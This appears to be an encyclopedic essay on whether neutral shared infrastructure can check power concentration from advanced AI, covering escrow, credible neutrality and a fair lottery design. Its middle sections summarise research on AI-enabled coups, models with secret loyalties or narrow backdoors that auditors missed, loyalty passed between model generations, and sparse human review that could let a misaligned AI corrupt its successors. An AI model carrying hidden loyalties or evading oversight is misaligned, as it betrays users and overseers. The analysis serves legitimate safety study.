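# Neutral infrastructure as a check on the concentration of power from advanced technology

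## What is neutral infrastructure?

Neutral infrastructure is a shared system or institution that many rival parties depend on and that favours none of them. Courts, payment networks and technical standards can all play this role, some better than others. In debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), some writers propose it as a safeguard against extreme power concentration, in which a small group makes the important decisions about the future and nobody can effectively check it. The idea is much older than AI, and an episode from 1981 illustrates most of its elements.

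### An escrow between enemies

In January 1981, Iran still held 52 Americans it had kept captive since November 1979, and the United States held Iranian money it had frozen. Neither would hand over what it held first, since the other might then keep both the captives and the money. With Algeria mediating, they agreed to use an escrow, in which a third party holds money or goods and releases them only when an agreed condition is met.

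The *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* provided that Algeria would certify to its own central bank that the 52 hostages had safely left Iran, and the bank would then order the immediate release of everything in escrow. An Iran-US Claims Tribunal award (1986) recounts that on 20 January the United States moved Iranian assets from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the overseas branches of American banks into an account at the Bank of England in the Algerian central bank's name. Iran released the hostages the same day, according to the chronology in *The Day Algiers Secured the Release of American Hostages Held in Iran*, by the Embassy of Algeria in Washington.

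The escrow also made possible a bargain that the two sides could not have struck directly. A companion opinion from the Iran-US Claims Tribunal (1986) quotes an explanation by Warren Christopher, the chief American negotiator. Iran wanted all its overseas deposits back, which would have left the banks that had lent it money unprotected. So the banks gave up every deposit, and the escrow agent immediately sent most of the money back to them to pay off the loans. This let Iran formally recover all its deposits while the banks were still repaid.

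A swindler can use the same arrangement. In the bogus escrow scam, a fraudster agrees to trade through an escrow service that he secretly runs, and the service disappears after the victim pays in. The safety of escrow depends on whether both sides have good reason to trust whoever holds the money.

Algeria and the two banks were *intermediaries*, bodies or systems that stand between parties and carry, store, check or decide something for them. Algeria's officials checked that the hostages had gone, its central bank gave the order, and the Bank of England stored the money. This arrangement was not quite *infrastructure*, a shared system that many parties rely on to do other things, because the account served a single bargain. When the settlement called for another "mutually agreeable central bank", Iran and the United States had to consult again before choosing De Nederlandsche Bank in Amsterdam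 (Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad, 1981). Rivals that share infrastructure can skip this step because the third party is already in place.

In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, a founding paper of infrastructure studies, Star and Ruhleder (1996) thought the useful question was when something is infrastructure, and for whom. A cook relies on the water supply without thinking about it, for example, while a plumber works on it directly. Star and Ruhleder had studied a system that failed to become infrastructure, the Worm Community System, a shared digital library for about 1,400 scientists who study a tiny nematode. Over three years, while designers built the system, they interviewed and observed more than 100 biologists. Most of the people they spoke to liked it, but most never signed on, and many used the young World Wide Web instead.

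Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, draws on an earlier paper to identify three features the successful cases share: other people organise their work around the system, they need access to it to take part, and replacing it would cause serious disruption. A system that the powerful do not need to use is not infrastructure in this sense and does not restrain anyone, even if it is fair and well made.

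### Neutral between whom, about what

A system is neutral when it treats certain parties alike in a certain respect, so calling it neutral tells us little unless we specify both the parties and the respect. *Third-Party Actor Models*, Lottaz's study of neutral states, describes neutrality as a stance toward a conflict between others, which requires at least three parties. Lottaz imagines a man on the far side of the moon who has never heard of the Earth. When two countries go to war, the man takes no side, but hardly anyone would call him neutral, because he has no relation to the war.

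A party that is neutral in one conflict may not be neutral in another. The Soviet Union and Japan had a neutrality pact from April 1941 to August 1945, while each fought the other's allies.

Sarah Constantin (2025) argues in *Tech for Thinking* that people build impartial processes so that they can cooperate with others they disagree with. Her historical example is the Dutch Republic of the late sixteenth century, a patchwork of territories divided among Catholics, Calvinists and smaller sects, all trying to win independence from Habsburg Spain. No church was strong enough to force the others into submission, so the Republic wrote religious freedom into law. The freedom was limited, since the Calvinist church kept a privileged public place and Catholics could not worship openly, but it was enough to hold the alliance together, which is the standard Constantin would judge it by. In her view,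 a system doesn't need to be neutral between all conceivable positions, only between the actual or likely differences among people who might work together.

Constantin pictures a neutral system as a box in which people can safely put a disagreement. Suppose Alice and Bob would both gain from a joint venture but fear that an old disagreement will wreck it halfway through. They can go ahead if they both trust some procedure, such as arbitration, to handle the disagreement. If Bob suspects that Alice has rigged the procedure, he won't use it, even if she hasn't. So people must first see the system as neutral, though Constantin adds that in the long run an institution earns trust by deserving it. Some designers try to make neutral systems also look neutral through *credible neutrality*, which means that outsiders can check the neutrality for themselves from the rules and how they work in practice.

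### The objection that nothing is neutral

Many philosophers and social scientists doubt that infrastructure can be neutral. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems cannot answer political questions neutrally, and most of their argument applies more widely. They say there is no neutral point between left and right, because a moderate position is still a position, and that inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. Nor could anyone confirm neutrality afterwards, because a decision's consequences are too uncertain to add up and the intentions behind it can't be observed. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. He held that no one could achieve all three together and thought neutrality of effect plainly impossible.

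Scholars of infrastructure argue that every large system embodies standards, and that standards suit some people better than others. The internet, for example, does not work for a blind reader without a Braille terminal. Star and Ruhleder concluded that no system suits everyone, and they warned that casual talk of infrastructure can hide the "de facto standardization of a single, powerful group's agenda".

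Winner (1986), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, an essay first published in 1980, argued that technical things can embody power and authority. His best-known example was Robert Moses, the master builder of twentieth-century New York, who supposedly made the bridges over his parkways too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black residents away from the Long Island beaches. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story's many retellings and concluded that it was untrue. He also noted that the bridges were Winner's only immediately plausible case for the strongest form of his thesis, in which designers deliberately build the social results they want into physical structures. The weaker form, that a system can suit some people better than others even if its designers acted in good faith and intended no such result, does not depend on the bridges.

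Constantin grants that strict neutrality is impossible but thinks this hardly matters. Her example is a university course on algorithms and data structures. The course isn't perfectly neutral, since it takes lectures and grades for granted, excludes people who don't speak the language, and assumes that politics can be set aside during class. Yet people of nearly any party or religion can take it together and learn the same algorithms. She thinks the useful question is whether a given type and degree of neutrality does what people want it to do.

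Fisher and colleagues reach a conclusion close to hers, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight ways for AI systems to approximate it, each with a drawback. For example, a chatbot that refuses every political question treats all sides alike but doesn't help any of them, and one that presents every reasonable view has to decide which views are reasonable.

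This seems a good answer to the general objection, but it is a weaker answer to the scholars of infrastructure because it leaves open who decides what the job is. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which an international network of government AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a person, such as using websites or running software. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models itself.

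A missing record is not proof, and they say the division of work does not show whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone. But the pattern recurs in the twelve African testing projects they studied. Some of the teams had designed their own tests but did not control the data, funding, access to models or *compute* (the computing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, needed to train and run AI) that the tests relied on. None of those teams got beyond partial independence. Kenya took part in the exercise, and its staff are co-authors of the report, but others controlled the rules and the machinery.

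Even a designer who favours no one has to choose which kind of equal treatment to give up. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026), an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, points out that a sufficiently powerful AI system cannot be open to everyone, anonymous to everyone and safe for everyone at once, because some of its abilities could help a stranger make a pathogen. Identity checks place a heavier burden on a dissident, who may need anonymity, than on a bank.

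Another difficulty is that Constantin's test works poorly for infrastructure as Herrera defines it. Constantin takes both sides' willingness to use a box as evidence that it is fair enough. Iran and the United States could each have refused the Algerian escrow, so their consent was evidence that they found it fair enough. But infrastructure is by definition hard to do without. A small country that relies on a foreign payment network or cloud service will keep using it whether or not it thinks the terms are fair, so continued use is no longer a sign of trust. As a neutral system becomes more successful, the fact that people use it becomes weaker evidence that it is fair.

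### People who owe duties, and rules that run themselves

A neutral institution is a group of people who owe the same duties to all sides, as judges and librarians do. A neutral mechanism is a set of rules that runs without anyone's discretion, such as a coin toss or the software of the digital currency Bitcoin, which applies the same tests to every payment regardless of who sends it. Lottaz excludes platforms of this sort from his theory of neutrality because, he argues, a platform open to all on equal terms has no will of its own.

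A mechanism is attractive because nobody can bribe or frighten it. But it also cannot detect when someone is gaming it, and people wrote its rules and can usually rewrite them. Most working systems combine mechanisms with human judgment. In 1981 the release of the money was close to mechanical once Algeria's certificate arrived, but officials had to judge whether 52 people had safely left Iran.

Neutrality of process also differs from neutrality of outcome, and people who agree that a system should be "fair" may want opposite things from it. If a data centre sells compute to every customer at one posted price, its process is neutral, but the richest customer will probably get most of the compute. The operator can honestly promise neutral treatment even when the results are very unequal. To even out the results, it would have to treat customers differently, through discounts or quotas. It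 would then need a procedure for setting these that customers accept, so a demand for neutral outcomes also becomes a question about process.

### The central claim

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time. Its *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) likens AI to railroads and electricity, and fears that a handful of private companies could gradually come to decide who may work at the frontier. Advanced technology could concentrate power in several ways, and neutral infrastructure most directly addresses control of something that everyone needs.

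In its strongest form, the claim for neutral infrastructure is that if no faction controls the systems everyone depends on, no faction can shut the others out, because excluding a rival requires control of something the rival cannot do without. The strongest faction also needs these systems, so it would hurt itself by wrecking them.

An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) applies part of this to compute. Its writers built Gonka, a decentralised network that pools AI chips from independent owners, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. Their model is Bitcoin, which has no central gatekeeper, and they expect an open network to limit the power that any single actor can extract. They promise that the big cloud companies would become optional and that nobody would have to depend on the network, which is more modest than the central claim.

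The strong version requires much more. "Everyone" has to include the strongest party, and a company with its own chips and its own frontier model can ignore a shared system as easily as the worm biologists ignored theirs. "No faction controls" has to hold at every layer, from the factories that make the chips to the people who can change the rules. Even then, only exclusion is ruled out, so a faction that cannot cut off its rivals may still get ahead of them.

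## How could advanced technology concentrate power?

Neutral infrastructure restrains a faction only while that faction depends on the same things as everyone else. New technology has changed who depends on whom many times, and not always in favour of the people already in charge.

### Technologies that moved power before

The printing press helped to move power in Europe from the church towards city merchants, and factory machines moved it from landowners to capitalists and towards the countries that industrialised. Rose Hadshar gives both examples in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

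Firearms may have helped to spread power within Europe, but they also helped to concentrate it overseas. An armoured knight needed a horse, expensive equipment and years of practice, while a recruit could learn to use a musket in weeks. Rulers who wanted strong armies came to depend on large numbers of ordinary men and on the taxes that paid for them. Some scholars see this dependence as one reason European governments later gave their people more say, though they disagree about how much it contributed. Overseas, firearms helped a few European states to conquer peoples who had fewer of them.

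Mass surveillance has mostly strengthened governments, but it used to take a lot of labour. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informants in a country of about 16 million. Staff had to open letters and write up phone calls. The state also needed people who would act on what the Stasi learned. When about 70,000 protesters marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the armed units waiting nearby did not stop them.

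### Why rulers need so many people

Even dictators rely on others, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Armies need soldiers, governments need officials, and the economy that pays for both needs workers. Any of these people can refuse, leak or work slowly. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Hadshar argues that whoever leads a large undertaking has to convince a great many people that it is at least acceptable.

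A few soldiers can overthrow a government if the rest of the army does not move against them. About 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. The political scientist Naunihal Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each unit acts on its guess about what the others will do. Soldiers in mature democracies are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so almost nobody attempts a coup. Even after a successful coup, the soldiers who led it still need thousands of people to run the country.

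AI could remove rulers' need for other people's cooperation. If machines could fight, administer and produce as well as people can, a ruler would not have to persuade anyone to do these things, and strikes would not work because nobody would need the strikers' labour. Earlier machines replaced particular kinds of work, such as copying manuscripts or spinning thread, and left people plenty of other things to do. Hadshar thinks AI is different because it could replace many kinds of work at once.

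Nobody knows when, or whether, this will happen. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and that all human occupations would be fully automated by 2116. The two questions sound almost the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that the respondents had no settled view. AI has advanced a great deal since they answered.

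### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors: AI workforces that are openly loyal to a leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. They are concerned with AI that would outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and so be far more capable than any system that existed when they wrote.

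An openly loyal workforce could arise without anyone plotting it. Suppose a government in a tense standoff buys combat robots in a hurry. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants them to obey his orders, and everyone agrees that they should also obey the law. The developers train them to do both but never settle which takes priority when an order is illegal. The robots may then carry out an illegal order that a human soldier might refuse.

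Davidson and his co-authors do not expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default. They expect people to scrutinize military and government systems closely and push for them to follow the law. But it is hard to specify what following the law means in the cases that matter most, such as a constitutional crisis in which two authorities may each claim the law is on their side. Few commanders would want an AI system to decide between them.

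A *secret loyalty* is harder to debate publicly because the public does not know it exists. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as having one when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to the people who use or audit it. The actor, whom researchers call the *principal*, might be a state, a company or one executive. Secret loyalties vary in what triggers them and in what the model then does. A model with a narrow one might insert a particular flaw into software whenever it meets a certain password. A model with a broad one would look for chances to help the principal in every conversation and choose its own methods.

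In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company said it had not intended this, and that the behaviour came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. A deployed model had still favoured one man's opinions without its users being told, though if the company's explanation is right, this was not a secret loyalty in the strict sense, because nobody put it there on purpose.

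More alarmingly, loyalty to one person could spread between AI models. A chief executive who had replaced most of his researchers with obedient AI could order it to build loyalty to him into the next generation of models. That generation could build the same loyalty into the one after, and eventually an army or ministry would buy the result without anyone but the chief executive needing to know about the loyalty.

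Researchers have trained models with narrow secret loyalties that auditors failed to detect by testing and questioning them, but it is still unclear whether anyone can build models with broad ones. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders know roughly what to look for, because a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary. They can list likely beneficiaries and check whether a model treats any of them better than comparable people or companies. Hadshar adds that the training data might reveal the loyalty, but cautions that auditors may not get enough access or may have much weaker AI than the company they are auditing. Other proposed defences include monitoring tools from an independent supplier and controls on the training process that bind executives as well as staff.

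Hidden loyalties would be especially damaging in shared systems. Rivals who share an AI arbitrator could read all its published rules and find nothing wrong, even if the model applying those rules secretly favoured one side.

Exclusive access to advanced AI matters because people with equally capable AI could keep one another in check. Davidson and his co-authors expect access to narrow both among companies and within them. Rising costs and faster progress at the frontier could leave few serious competitors, and a government might merge those that remain. Inside a company, managers would have good reasons to keep dangerous AI abilities from the public, and then from most employees. A chief executive could still demand unrestricted use, citing productivity. A small group with that access might not need anyone to deploy its AI in the army, because it could hack into the army's autonomous weapons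 or secretly build its own.

Each risk factor makes the others worse. An executive with far better AI than any auditor could more easily hide a model's loyalty to him, and an openly loyal workforce would do the hiding for him. Secretly loyal models could then give him their best work while giving his opponents subtly bad advice.

This argument is about mechanisms, and the scenarios that illustrate it are invented. It does not depend on one company being far ahead, though Forethought thinks a single dominant project would make the danger much greater. It assumes that AI obeys, or appears to. Hadshar notes that a would-be dictator might hold back for fear that misaligned AI, which does not reliably pursue the goals its makers or users want, could turn on him.

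### Wealth and information

A group might also come to dominate without seizing anything. Human labour costs roughly $50 trillion a year, about half of world output. If AI did most of that work, much of the money would go to the owners of the AI and the machines. Hadshar worries mainly about how this would affect governments. At present even a selfish government has reasons to keep its people healthy and educated, because they pay taxes and might otherwise rebel. A government that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have less reason to do so, much as some oil states can ignore citizens whom they barely tax. Elections might continue, but the economy could change several times over between them.

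People can organise against a loss of power only if they notice it. Hadshar calls interference with this ability *epistemic*, meaning that it concerns what people know and how they come to know it. Companies could keep their most important work secret. Events could also move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow, and people who rely on AI advisers could pick up a bias towards the companies that made those advisers. The bias need not be deliberate, since a developer may never have checked for it.

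In Hadshar's invented example, an American council that directs national AI development runs on systems from one company, Apex. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's models predict an economic collapse, citizens' AI advisers tell them the merger serves the national interest, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Nobody outside Apex has AI good enough to detect the bias in this advice.

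Hadshar says this route is the least well studied and doubts that it would be enough alone. The experts she spoke to disagreed about which route matters most. She also co-wrote the coups report, so the two works are not independent evidence.

### Could one actor outgrow the rest of the world?

The economic route has an extreme version, in which one actor grows so much faster than everyone else that the others stop mattering. Suppose that actor starts with 10% of world output and doubles its output every year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at 1 to 9 and is multiplied each year by 2/1.03, or about 1.94. It has 99% of world output when the ratio reaches 99 to 1, which takes ln(891)/ln(1.94), or a little over ten years. Starting from a world output of $110 trillion:

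| Year | Leader's output ($ trillion) | Everyone else's ($ trillion) | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 99 | 10% |
| 3 | 88 | 108 | 45% |
| 5 | 352 | 115 | 75% |
| 7 | 1,408 | 122 | 92% |
| 10 | 11,264 | 133 | 98.8% |

By the end of the decade, the rest of the world is a third richer but economically almost irrelevant. The actor's starting size matters little. One that started with 0.6% of world output, about the size of Walmart's revenue, would need 14 to 15 years to reach the same position.

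How far a leader pulls ahead depends on how much faster it grows than others and for how long. In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. If the leader kept its advantage for only three years and everyone then grew equally fast, its share would stop at 45%. If the others copied enough to grow by 50% a year, the leader would need about 24 years to reach 99%, and a rival could close the gap at any point before then.

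In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson argues that once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn output directly into more workers, who produce more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger. In his simple model, output follows Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times the current output, so an economy twice the size grows twice as fast and an early lead keeps widening, even if k is the same for every country. He notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much.

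The model's first omission is trade. If countries trade freely, what matters is the size of the trading bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share by leading in AI, and that it and its allies together already have it.

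No country can make everything it needs. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. He still thinks a leader might accept the loss, or separate gradually, if growth were fast enough to make it up quickly.

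The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that technology spreads. The leader has to discover things that others can then copy. Even if America had a large lead in AI, most of the world's factories and workers would be elsewhere, so American companies would profit by selling their AI's services abroad. A German factory, for example, would follow the AI's instructions to build advanced robots in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies were competing to make. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading, and he is unsure whether it would make that effort.

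A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks the essay gives too much weight to other countries copying the leader's technology. The commenter argues that once AI systems do the research, hardly any humans will know the secrets, so few people could leak them and spies would have nowhere to work. In the commenter's view, even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months. This seems plausible for knowledge that stays inside a data centre, but less so for robots and chips, which customers can take apart.

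Winning this way would also set a precedent that the winners could use against each other. If 51 people out of 100 can band together and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might prefer that no group try it. But Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold the winners together, and if the winner were a single country, its government could stop any faction from breaking away.

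A single company would find it harder. It would have to monopolise the best AI and then use the head start to acquire more physical capital than everyone else, about $400 trillion worth. If it started with $1 trillion, its capital would have to double nine times. Davidson considers a company with nine months to do this, so its capital would have to double every month. He estimates that just after human-level AI the doubling would happen about once a year, and at that pace the company would need nearly nine years. He later added that faster doubling seemed more plausible to him if AI had first rapidly improved its own software.

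Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention, which may be the most important omission. In the calculation above, the leader needs more than three years to reach half of world output. Until then, the others combined are richer than the leader and can see what is happening. They could refuse to sell it chips, or attack it. An actor that got through those years might make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

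### Why power might stay spread out

People who argue over whether AI is "concentrated" often mean different things. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, a forum essay, separates the development of the best models, the provision of AI services to customers, and control over what the AI does. If two or three companies developed all the best models but licensed them to hundreds of providers, whose customers decided how to use them, development would be concentrated but control would not. Today a few companies lead in development and also sell much of the access to AI, but hundreds of millions of users decide what to use it for.

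A reader objected that the three depend on one another, since a company that controls the models or the servers can cut everybody off. The essayist replied that Amazon ultimately controls the servers it rents out but lets customers run what they like on them, because it depends on their payments. Contracts and law could protect customers further, as they protect bank depositors.

This describes the present well, but Amazon shows restraint because it needs customers. A company whose AI could earn more by working for the company itself would not need customers in the same way. Control can therefore look widely shared until the owner stops depending on the users. The essayist accepts that outsiders could be mistaken about who was really in control, and mentions that a government could always nationalise AI.

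Hadshar gives several further reasons power might stay spread out. AI may prove less powerful than people fear, or its self-improvement may stall, letting developers who are behind catch up. Progress might come to depend less on expensive training and more on computation at the time of use, which more organisations could afford. And people who have power now, including voters, will fight to keep it if they can tell what is happening.

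### Recent evidence

Compute is the most unevenly shared ingredient of AI. The United States hosts most of the world's AI computing power, and China is a distant second. The companies that own it are spending on a scale few others could match. Alphabet, Google's parent, expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). But no one country controls the whole supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML.

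Ideas have spread much more easily. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. About four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of similar ability that anyone could download and run. DeepSeek charged less than a twentieth of what OpenAI charged for o1. Davidson thinks OpenAI's announcement helped rivals because it included a graph of how performance improved as the model spent more computation on its answers.

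Cheap, downloadable models spread control over AI, but running millions of copies still requires data centres. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that commercial pressure was keeping research private that laboratories might once have shared, and that shortages of memory chips were slowing everyone down.

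The strongest reason to expect a lasting lead is that AI might speed up AI research, so that whoever is ahead pulls further ahead. The evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" is level 4 on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no work at level 5.

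To get the 26% figure, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude was therefore grading its own share of the work, though a consistent bias would distort the estimated share more than its rise. The share of tasks also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Even if Claude's tasks took up 26% of working time and it did them instantly, research would go only about 35% faster if the rest took as long as before.

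In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. It had surveyed 12 senior staff and tracked an internal index of 92 tests, according to the Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human work. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, about 30% faster than the earlier 0.091. That difference is too small to rule out chance, so the company may have a modest speed-up that it cannot yet detect. The company attributed the above-trend score of its model Gemini 4 Argon to more investment and computing power.

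Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had succeeded Hassabis in August, told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors was driving the recent leap in Google's models. He may be right about the models released since Argon, but he was also promoting them. The October assessment is better evidence because it included numbers that readers could weigh against the company's interest.

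Someone trying to seize power through AI may benefit more from a lack of human oversight than from full automation. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, infer that humans review about one transcript in a million overall, or fewer. Their main worry is that a misaligned AI could corrupt its successors unnoticed, but the same lack of review would help an executive who wanted to build a secret loyalty into an AI. For now, senior people still set research directions and make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

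Pistillo and colleagues quote the companies' expectation that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". No such lead had appeared among public models by the end of 2026. Google released four new Gemini models within a few months and was again competing with OpenAI and Anthropic at the top of industry tests. However, public models are imperfect evidence of who is ahead, because companies use their strongest systems internally for months before releasing them, and a company that had begun to build a lasting lead would have little reason to disclose it.

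## What makes an intermediary credibly neutral?

Rivals who share a system cannot rely on one another's assurances about it, so they need to be able to check it themselves. Vitalik Buterin (2020), a co-founder of the payment and computing network Ethereum, wrote an influential essay on how to make this possible.

### Buterin's four rules

Buterin defines a *mechanism* as an algorithm plus incentives. It takes in information from many people and uses it to make a decision they care about. In an auction, for example, people submit bids, and the rules determine who gets the item and what the winner pays. The incentives matter because people will submit false information if they gain by it.

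In Buterin's account, a mechanism is credibly neutral if anyone can easily see from its design that it does not discriminate for or against particular people. Its neutrality has to be visible because nobody wants to join a shared system that the others may abandon the next day. Constantin's Bob would refuse a procedure that he suspected Alice had rigged. Buterin adds that Bob should also avoid a fair procedure if he expects Alice to think it unfair and leave. Everyone has to see that the rules are fair, and see that everyone else sees it. Buterin therefore wants the neutrality to be plain enough that a relatively uneducated person could recognise it even while propagandists were attacking the system.

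Buterin gives four rules for designing a credibly neutral mechanism. The first is to write no specific people or outcomes into it. The mechanism can pay two coins to whoever adds the next batch of transactions to a digital ledger, but it can't pay 1,000 coins to Bob by name, even if he deserves them. Buterin wants outcomes to come from what participants do. In a market, for example, people stop buying Charlie's widgets if they are useless, and nobody has to make an official judgment about them.

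The designers should also publish the rules and let anyone check that the operator follows them, since publishing a rule does little good if the operator can ignore it unnoticed. Users' inputs can stay private during these checks. For instance, cryptographers can prove that an election count is correct without revealing anyone's vote.

Buterin's third rule is to keep the mechanism simple. If it has fifty settings that interact in complicated ways, a designer can probably find a combination that produces the result he wants. With only one or two settings, he can still favour a broad group, such as the rich, but he can't easily favour a particular friend.

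Finally, the designers should seldom change the rules. People who write a rule today don't know who will be able to benefit from it years later, but each time they revise it, they can use what they have since learned about who their friends and enemies are and what would help or hurt them.

Like Constantin, Buterin accepts that complete neutrality is impossible, and he criticises people who reject anything short of it. Early blockchains (shared ledgers that many computers maintain together) paid the people who ran the machines but paid developers almost nothing, partly because it is easier to verify who ran a machine than who counts as a developer. He thought this left development badly underfunded. When no neutral solution exists, he would temporarily accept a less neutral one that has a time limit or that people can abandon.

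### Sharing out 1,000 places

Suppose 4,000 qualified organisations apply for access to an AI system, but its developer can admit only 1,000. The developer could publish a list of names, appoint a committee to choose, or hold a public lottery.

| | No names or outcomes in the rules | Open and checkable | Simple | Seldom changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named list | Fails | Anyone can read the list, but not the reasons for it | Yes | Needs a new list each round |
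| Committee | Passes on paper | Outsiders cannot repeat a judgment | Rarely, as criteria pile up | Shifts with members and priorities |
| Public lottery | Passes | Anyone can repeat the draw | Yes | Can stay the same for years |

The named list at least makes clear who was favoured, but the 3,000 organisations left off it can't point to any rule they failed to meet.

A committee can use information that a lottery ignores. If 100 of the applicants were hospitals that would make far better use of the system than anyone else, a committee could admit all of them, while a lottery would admit about 25. However, the committee can't prove it turned anyone down for the stated reasons, and 3,000 rejected applicants have a motive to doubt it. A published scoring formula would help outsiders check the result, but it would give power to whoever sets the weights. A few points for "experience with advanced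 AI" could favour the developer's existing customers without naming them.

In the lottery, every applicant has a one-in-four chance, so nobody can complain of being singled out. People can still dispute who counts as qualified, because somebody decided that 4,000 organisations met the standard and others did not. Applicants can also raise their chances by entering through subsidiaries. A firm that enters through ten has about a 94% chance of winning at least one place, so somebody has to check that the applicants are really separate.

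Like a lottery, an auction would pass all four of Buterin's rules, and the richest applicants would win it. The rules can exclude a named list but give the developer no basis for choosing between a lottery and an auction.

### Drawing a number that nobody controls

The lottery is fair only if its random number is drawn fairly. If the developer draws the number in private, the applicants again have to trust the developer.

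Several parties can draw a random number together by first committing to hidden values and then revealing them. Suppose the parties are the developer, a regulator and an association of applicants. They number the applicants from 0 to 3,999 and publish the list. Each party secretly picks a number in that range and publishes a *commitment*, a digital fingerprint calculated from its name, its number and a long random string. Nobody can work out the number from the fingerprint, and the party cannot later find a different number that produces the same fingerprint. Once all three fingerprints are public, the parties reveal their numbers and strings, and anyone can recalculate the fingerprints to check that no party changed its number.

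If the numbers are 1,204, 3,377 and 2,950, they add up to 7,531, and subtracting 4,000 leaves 3,531. The places go to applicant 3,531 and the next 999 on the list, starting again from 0 after 3,999.

One honest party is enough to make this fair. Suppose the developer and the regulator collude, and their numbers add up to 4,154. They had to commit before seeing the association's number, so they can't adjust their total to suit it. Each of the 4,000 numbers the association might have picked leads to a different starting point, so if it picked at random, every starting point is equally likely.

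The last party to reveal its number can still cheat, because it has seen the other numbers and can work out the result first. If it dislikes the result, it can refuse to reveal and blame a crashed computer. Whether the others go on without its number or start again, it in effect gets a second draw. This raises a favoured applicant's chance of a place from 25% to 44%. Two colluding parties who reveal last can choose among four results, and ten can choose among 1,024.

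One remedy is to make each party pay a deposit, which it loses if it doesn't reveal its number. This works only if the deposit is worth more than the party could gain by cheating. Another remedy is threshold control, in which a set share of separate trustees, such as three of five, can together reveal a missing number without its owner's help.

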